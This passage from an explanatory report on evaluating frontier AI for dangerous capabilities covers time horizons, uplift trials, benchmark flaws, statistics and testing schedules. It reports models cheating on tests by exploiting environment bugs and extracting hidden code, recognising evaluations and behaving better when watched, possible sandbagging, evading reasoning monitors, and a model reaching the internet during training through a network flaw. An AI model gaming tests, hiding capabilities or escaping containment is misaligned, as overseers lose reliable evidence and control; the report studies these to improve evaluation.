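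In June 2026, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem worse. The model exploited flaws in METR's test environment, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

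AISI calculates horizons for cyber tasks and reports the 80% point. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, although this understates what the newest models can do. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

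Other problems make models look better than they are. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two thirds of the tasks METR took from one of its main sources pose some risk of contamination, and that models' training data contains solutions to around a third. A model might therefore remember an answer instead of working it out. The article argues that the way the human times were collected is an even greater concern. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic marking. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

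These objections matter less for tracking a trend than for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the same flaws affect every model about equally, a rising horizon still shows that models are improving. But a developer that wants to know whether AI could replace its researchers needs to know how a 16-hour task in METR's suite compares with an ordinary week of their work, and results from the suite cannot establish that.

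### Human uplift trials

An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what the weapons thresholds describe. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same tasks, and compare success rates. The main result is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people were twice as likely to succeed with it.

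Few public studies had done this in a real laboratory before 2025. Most tested planning on paper, and the laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

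The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. Their five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They tried to produce a virus that laboratories routinely use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

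The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Results on the individual tasks look somewhat better for AI, with higher success rates on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, narrowly missing the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight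 than one planned in advance.

The trial leaves open whether AI has an important effect. Hong and colleagues designed it for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people in total completed the central tasks. The researchers calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The estimated range runs from AI reducing success by about a quarter to increasing it more than two and a half times.

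In the earlier example, an attack has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year without AI. If AI changed the success rate of attacks by the same ratio as it changed success on a typical laboratory task, the central estimate would be 420 more expected deaths a year, with a range from 260 fewer to 1,620 more. A regulator with a limit of 500 added deaths a year could not use this trial to decide whether the models were acceptable, even if it knew every other number exactly.

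It is also uncertain how far the trial's results apply to a real attack. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. A determined attacker, however, might learn to use the models better than the participants did. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although using AI more did not predict success at growing cells. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

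The trial suits OpenAI's High threshold fairly well, because its comparison, internet access without AI, is close to the framework's baseline of the tools available in 2021. The bigger problem is that the trial's models were soon out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in August 2025, two weeks before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. They caution against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Trials that take months to plan, run and analyse will often have this problem, which is one reason developers still depend on question sets.

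### Measures of AI research automation

Thresholds for automated AI research concern what happens inside a company over many months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect real automation. The scores also do not show whether AI accelerates dangerous capabilities more than safety work, or whether people can still oversee research as it speeds up. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop, points out that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, which makes monitoring harder for outsiders.

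Developers can start with records they already have. Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code AI agents write on their own, how long a research task they can take over, and how helpful technical staff find them. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That share shows heavy use, but a company can write far more code without its models improving much faster.

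Staff opinions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The result is specific to those tools and developers, and the tools have improved greatly since, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution about later surveys. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI of early 2026, they reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR itself sees reasons to doubt this figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, raises a similar objection.

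METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that repeating the trial would no longer give reliable results. Some developers declined to take part, or left certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. This left the people and tasks that AI helped least. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer measures how much they get done.

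In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examines internal records, including Slack messages, and rates its AI research and development work on a scale created by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

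The share of measured work led by Claude rose quickly, from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By then, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area at AL5. These figures suggest that the company was still some way from being able to replace all its researchers, which is one of its two tests for automated AI research.

The index cannot be converted into a rate of progress, because the same 26% could go with a large speed-up or hardly any. Suppose AI takes over 26 days of work in a 100-day project and finishes it instantly. If nothing else changes, the project takes 74 days, which is about 1.35 times as fast. But AI may also shorten the other 74 days, or its share may be finished early and then have to wait for people or computing power. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have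 no standard method for measuring this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

Anthropic released figures relevant to the other questions Chan and colleagues raise. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself was driving. The company also said that an automated monitor checked every action before agents on its most-used internal platform carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. This low rate is hard to interpret without a separate test of the monitor, because it may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

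Anthropic's other test is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Nobody can observe how fast capabilities would have improved without significant help from AI, so Anthropic has to estimate that rate from earlier years and from judgments about how much AI contributed. According to Benzinga, the company said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. It later declared the threshold met, relying partly on what it expected from future models.

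A measure of pace is still useful. METR objected in its review that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A count of the jobs AI can take over would not reveal such acceleration. But both the index and the estimate of pace depend on Anthropic's own records and judgments, so outsiders without them cannot repeat either calculation.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

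A test that can show that a model has a dangerous capability often cannot show that the model lacks it. Testers can conclude that a model has the capability only if it succeeds at a task at least as hard as the threshold describes. They can rule the capability out only if the model fails at a task no harder than that, after they have made a serious effort to help it succeed.

| Threat | Indicator | What a high result shows | What a low result shows |
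|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Question sets | The model has relevant knowledge, which a novice may or may not be able to use | The model probably can't guide a novice, but leading models no longer score low |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Laboratory uplift trials | The model helps people with real parts of the work | Little, unless the trial is large and the models are current |
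| Cyberattacks | Capture-the-flag challenges | The model has particular skills | The model is unlikely to manage a complete attack |
| Cyberattacks | Attack ranges | The model can take over networks defended about as well as the range | The model is unlikely to manage better-defended networks |
| Automated AI research | Time horizons | The model can do long, well-specified software tasks | The model is unlikely to replace researchers |
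| Automated AI research | Anthropic's automation index | AI leads much of the work, at an unknown gain in speed | AI is not close to replacing the staff |
| Automated AI research | Estimates of pace | Research has accelerated, if the estimate of progress without AI is right | AI has not yet accelerated research much, with the same proviso |

The Last Ones range is easier than a real attack on a defended network, so it is better suited to ruling out the ability to carry out such an attack than to confirming it. If Mythos Preview had failed early in every attempt, AISI would have had good grounds to say that the model could not take over a defended network either. Because the model succeeded, AISI needs a harder range to find out whether it can.

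Failed tests also need careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems. The AI Security Institute therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version completed the range the following month, so it would have been a mistake to treat the April result as proof of safety.

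As models improve, they start passing the easy tests, and developers lose their evidence that a model lacks a capability before anyone has evidence that the model has it. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. In this situation, developers have to either build harder tests, which takes time, or judge the capability from other evidence.

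METR has already had to make such a judgment. In November 2025 it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk improvement on earlier models, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate was imprecise, but even the upper end of METR's range was below six hours, far less than the weeks or months a research project can take. Seven months later, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for automated AI research. It had no horizon estimate it trusted for that model, and based its conclusion on other test scores provided by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

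## How far a test result can be trusted

An evaluation can give a wrong result because testers ran it too few times, set the model up badly or used a faulty test, or because the model cheated or recognised the test. Depending on the error, the model may look more or less capable than it is. Underestimating its capabilities is more serious for monitoring, because a developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

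### Too few attempts

Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the best single estimate of its success rate is 30%. But a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could easily have produced the same count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

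For pass-or-fail results, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3 and the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For the later version, which succeeded in 6 of 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap a great deal. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time.

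Many developers use a simpler textbook formula, which takes the observed success rate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every attempt, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval performed well even on small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for pass-or-fail tests.

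Suppose a model fails all ten attempts. The highest success rate that is still plausible is the one that would produce ten failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in a row show only, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 26%. Dividing three by the number of failures gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, known as the "rule of three". The limit is about 3% after a hundred failures in a row and about 0.3% after a thousand.

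Low success rates matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Yet the same model would fail every attempt in a ten-attempt test about 60% of the time. Testers would need to see 59 failures in a row, with no successes, to exclude a success rate of 5% or higher with 95% confidence.

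The 99% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. A model that gets stuck at the same point every time will gain little from another hundred tries. An average of 5% across many tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. Real attackers may not get a hundred attempts, because a failed attack on a live network can alert its defenders. But someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can make as many attempts as their budget allows.

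### Weak elicitation

More attempts don't help much if all of them use a poor set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It doesn't test a dangerous capability, but it shows how much the set-up can matter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026.

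The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long. The two headline scores also used different reasoning effort settings, but at maximum effort Astra still scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness.

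OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

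ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Comparing scores from different harnesses causes problems. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that was widely repeated, including by TNW itself.

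For a capability threshold, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because a skilled attacker will look for the set-up that works best. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and developers don't always have a strong reason to correct it. OpenAI investigated a low score on a benchmark where a high score is good publicity, but a developer whose model scores low on a weapons test may accept the result without investigating.

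A reader can judge the effort only if the developer describes it. A report on elicitation should state:

- which version of the model the testers used, and whether it still refused dangerous requests
- the harness, tools, prompts, and settings for reasoning and memory
- the number of attempts, the computing budget for each, and whether scores were still rising at the limit
- any further training the model received for the task
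- who did the work, how long they spent, and which other set-ups they tried
- where the model got stuck, and whether a person could have helped it past that point

The AI Security Institute's account of its attack ranges covers the third item well, because it gives the token limit and notes that scores were still rising at that limit.

### Faulty and leaked tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Three experts screened each problem in 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the benchmark and advises developers to stop using it.

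OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems had material flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't named in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't require.

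These percentages, including the 59.4%, apply to problems that a strong model had struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the apparent slowdown in AI progress may partly have been due to the benchmark running out of solvable problems.

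Leaked answers inflate scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers often train models on the open-source projects they come from. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software, which mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required.

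A flawed test can therefore give false reassurance, and a leaked one can give a false alarm. If a test is both flawed and leaked, testers can't assume that the errors cancel out. The remedy is to write new problems, keep them private, and have people check both the failures and the surprising successes. Business Standard reports similar advice from Anthropic in November 2026, along with a caution about AI systems that grade other models' answers. Such a grader might rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning.

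Replacing a test doesn't always solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as an alternative in February 2026. NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

### Models that cheat

Even a sound test problem gives a misleading result if the model cheats. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests.

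The three time horizons that METR calculated for the model differ only in how they treat the cheating, and the uncertainty around them is large:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives too high a figure if the model cheated because it couldn't do the work. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left so little data for the long tasks that the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR trusts none of the three figures because the result depends so much on this choice.

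Testers find cheating by reading the records of each attempt. They can then repair the environment and run the affected tasks again, although a model may find another weakness. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer wording may help. Until testers have a result unaffected by cheating, it is better to publish all the estimates than to choose one.

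Some kinds of cheating are themselves evidence of a capability. If a model extracts hidden source code from a test environment, a single score can't show both that it failed the programming task as METR defined it and that it used a skill useful for breaking into computer systems.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also harder to trust if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model which of the two sources a record came from.

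Li and colleagues scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognize tests without being prompted, provided that it answers honestly.

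Testers can also count how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about how it would be scored after training aimed solely at improving its capabilities. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within months. These counts are lower limits, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

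A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

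The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or incorrect purpose changed the results substantially. The comparison is limited because the real cases only roughly matched the tests and there were only six models.

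Other models do behave better when they have reason to think someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it tentative. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

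A pass is less reassuring if models can recognise the test, because a model with a dangerous propensity may then pass too. Suppose that a well-behaved model passes a safety test 95% of the time and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time. If both kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that the model is well behaved from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If the badly behaved model instead recognises the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does, its overall pass rate rises to 84%. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to only 53%, which provides almost no reassurance.

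When a model recognizes that its capabilities are being tested, this mostly makes low scores less reliable. The model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't take over a simulated network without the ability to do so. Testers can therefore take a high score seriously if they have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, but they need evidence that the model was trying before they trust a low score.

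Testers can make tests more realistic, although OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. They can also compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only after people have started using the model. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can alter the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Readable reasoning also helps, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers ensure it stays readable. That may get harder, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

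### When failure is evidence of absence

Suppose a model fails in ten attempts to take over a defended corporate network, and its developer wants to claim that it cannot do so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates several questions about such a claim, including whether the test measures the intended ability, whether its setting resembles real use, and what conclusion the result can support. The ten failures alone are not enough to answer any of these questions.

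A developer claiming that its model falls below a threshold should first show that the test task was no harder than the threshold requires and that it was possible to complete, for example by having a skilled person complete it with the same tools. The developer should then describe its elicitation and show that more computing power, better tools and further training no longer brought the model much closer to success. It also needs records of where the attempts failed and some evidence that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. For example, testers could check whether the model failed at steps it routinely completes in ordinary work. The claim should name the model version and tools it covers, because a new harness can make the result out of date.

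The number of test attempts should depend on the threat. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts and the developer wants the total chance of success to be below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%. Showing this from failures alone would take about 5,840 failed test attempts in a row, which would be extremely expensive on an attack range that uses up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

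How far a model gets before failing can provide stronger evidence than the success count alone, with fewer attempts. If a model never gets past step 5 of a 32-step attack, and the records show that it lacks a skill needed for many later steps, fifty failed attempts may be more convincing than the success count suggests. If it regularly reaches step 30, even several hundred failures would be weak reassurance, because a small improvement could let it complete the attack.

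One objection is that no developer can prove a capability is absent, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and training method, and someone outside the company may always find a better one. OpenAI makes a similar point about alignment, saying that exhaustive testing is impossible. If developers must nevertheless prove absence, they will have to treat every model as dangerous, and the thresholds will no longer distinguish between models.

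But the standard requires only a limited claim about a stated task, level of effort and number of attempts, with enough evidence for others to judge it, not proof against every possible method. Developers can meet it when a model is far below the threshold, because a large safety margin makes up for a good deal of imperfect testing. METR could do so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, despite an imprecise estimate of the model's time horizon. OpenAI argues that several imperfect methods together give stronger evidence than any one alone, which is right as long as they don't all fail for the same reason.

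The objection is much stronger for models near a threshold. Their safety margin is small, the older tests are saturated, and the models are better at recognising the new ones. In some of these cases, a developer won't be able to meet the standard with reasonable effort. It should then report that it has not ruled the capability out, rather than that the model lacks it.

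## When tests are run and how a company decides

When a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, its options depend on how early it finds out. It can stop a training run or restrict a model it hasn't released, but it can't get a model's weights back once it has published them.

### Four points at which to test

Developers can test a model during training, before their own staff use it, before release and after release. Later tests are more realistic because the model is closer to its final form, but they leave less time to respond.

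During training, testers work with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If a checkpoint already does well on a dangerous task, the developer can stop the run or prepare safeguards while it continues. If it does poorly, the result is less informative, since the finished model will have more training and better tools.

Training can be risky if the model can run code. On 20 September 2026, a research model used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access while the company was training it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, which tests both the containment and the models.

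The next test comes before employees use the model for practical work. At OpenAI, staff can connect a model to Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, so testers need to know both what the model can do and whether it respects restrictions. For automated AI research, this is the most important time to test, because a model could speed up or sabotage research without ever reaching a customer.

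Tests at this point can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, once some employees were using it, failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Before release, the developer can test the version that customers will use, with its safeguards in place. It should also test the model without them, because a capability threshold applies to the model itself.

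After release, a model has far more users than any developer could employ as testers. Some build better harnesses, and others find jailbreaks, which are ways around the model's refusals. A developer that keeps testing can notice when new tools have made an old result out of date. It can then tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have downloaded.

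### How often developers promise to test

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It is hard to test both often and thoroughly, since a laboratory uplift trial alone can take eight weeks.

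Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a schedule for reports but not for tests. The company promises a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, even if staff are already using the model, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

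OpenAI ties its tests to a model's stage. By November 2026, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The rule covers every new model but sets no date for retesting a model that stays at one stage while its tools improve.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that developers can adapt. Developers who adopt it repeat their evaluations when effective compute has grown fourfold since the last evaluated model, and at least every six months.

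The pace of progress determines whether the fourfold increase in effective compute or the six-month limit triggers testing first. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, so a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months (12 × log 4 / log 9) and the six-month limit comes first. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase would take 3.8 months, so the compute trigger would require tests sooner than the calendar limit.

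### How large the safety margin has to be

A developer that tests every six months may not learn that a model has crossed a threshold until almost six months later. To allow for this delay, it can set its alarm below the threshold. How far below depends on how fast the capability grows, how long the developer waits between tests, and how long it needs to put stronger safeguards in place.

Suppose that the indicator is a time horizon that doubles every D months. In the worst case, a model tests just below the alarm level A, so the developer carries on as before. The next test comes I months later, and the response takes another R months. By then the horizon has grown to

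A × 2^((I + R)/D)

To keep this from exceeding the threshold T, the developer has to set the alarm no higher than

A = T / 2^((I + R)/D)

As an illustration, a company might set a threshold of 24 hours, run tests every six months and need two months to respond. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles twice in those eight months, so the alarm has to be set at 24 / 4 = 6 hours. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. At that pace, the horizon doubles about 2.7 times in eight months, and the alarm has to be set at about 3.6 hours.

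More frequent tests allow a higher alarm level. With the same threshold and the same two-month response, the levels are:

| Time between tests | Alarm level with a 4-month doubling | Alarm level with an 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 3 months | 10.1 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 1 month | 14.3 hours | 11.8 hours |
| None (continuous testing) | 17.0 hours | 14.9 hours |

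Even with continuous testing, a sizeable margin remains because the developer needs time to respond. Building the safeguards in advance could shrink this margin.

The formula assumes that growth is steady and that the developer knows the doubling time. If a developer assumed a doubling time of four months and set its alarm at 6 hours, but the true figure was 89 days, the horizon could reach 40 hours before the safeguards were ready. A fixed margin, like the sixfold one that Anthropic dropped, is therefore right for only one rate of progress.

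Capabilities also grow unevenly from one model to the next. No margin based on an average doubling time would have covered the jump in Firefox exploits between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The formula also assumes accurate measurement. If a model's true horizon might be twice the measured one, the developer should halve the alarm level. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was wider than either margin in the example. One advantage of low alarm levels is that METR's current tasks measure short horizons much better than long ones.

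Finally, someone has to express the threshold as a time horizon, which is hardest for the weapons thresholds. The calculation is much more useful for showing how the margin depends on speed than for choosing the threshold.

One drawback of a lower alarm is that it goes off for more models that turn out to be harmless. METR's January estimate put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, just short of the 3.6-hour (216-minute) alarm. A developer with that alarm would have had to start preparing its safeguards in about August 2025, when GPT-5 came out.

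### Earlier warnings

A developer can also gain time by watching for the skills that a dangerous capability depends on. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, defines these as smaller components that a model must have to perform the dangerous action. It places them on a scale of increasing danger that ends in "red lines", where the risk becomes unacceptable.

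For the network attack, a developer might first track whether a model can map an unfamiliar network, then whether it can steal login details, then whether it can move between machines unnoticed. Each skill could trigger its own response, so the developer could prepare in steps. These skills are easier to test than "meaningful assistance". Companies could also agree on a common list of them, and Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start work on one before formal standards organisations take over.

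The approach works only if the components are necessary. If a model can take over a network by a different route, failing on one component doesn't rule out the threat. A model may also gain several components at once as its general skills improve, in which case a finely graded scale gives little extra warning.

METR's template instead relies on tests that take little effort to run. A developer whose models are well behind the frontier runs a few public benchmarks and compares the scores with limits set well below the level of human experts. For BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the template lists scores of 38.4% for the average expert and 33% for OpenAI's o1, and the developer chooses a lower figure as its limit. Once a model reaches any of the limits, the developer has to start the more demanding evaluations.

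Under the template, developers would also publish two scores for each danger. One is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The other is its best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. Anyone could then see whether a new model's score fell in the uncertain range between them.

The most ambitious part of the template would require a developer, before training a leading model further, to argue that the next round of training would not take it past a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The developer would base this argument on test results, records of the model's attempts and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from training compute, and a third party would have to approve it. This would give the earliest warning, but it depends on a forecast, and forecasts are least reliable for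 capabilities that emerge suddenly. METR itself cautions that these measures may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models.

### What one company's delay can achieve

Delaying the release of a dangerous model is less useful if other developers soon release similar ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the most capable models by about four months. If a company holds back a dangerous model, an open-weight model with similar abilities may be available about four months later. Users can remove that model's refusals, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

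Four months can still be very useful. Anthropic used its head start with Mythos Preview to let selected companies repair important software. The same delay would help less against a biological weapon, because developing vaccines or stockpiling protective equipment takes much longer than fixing a program.

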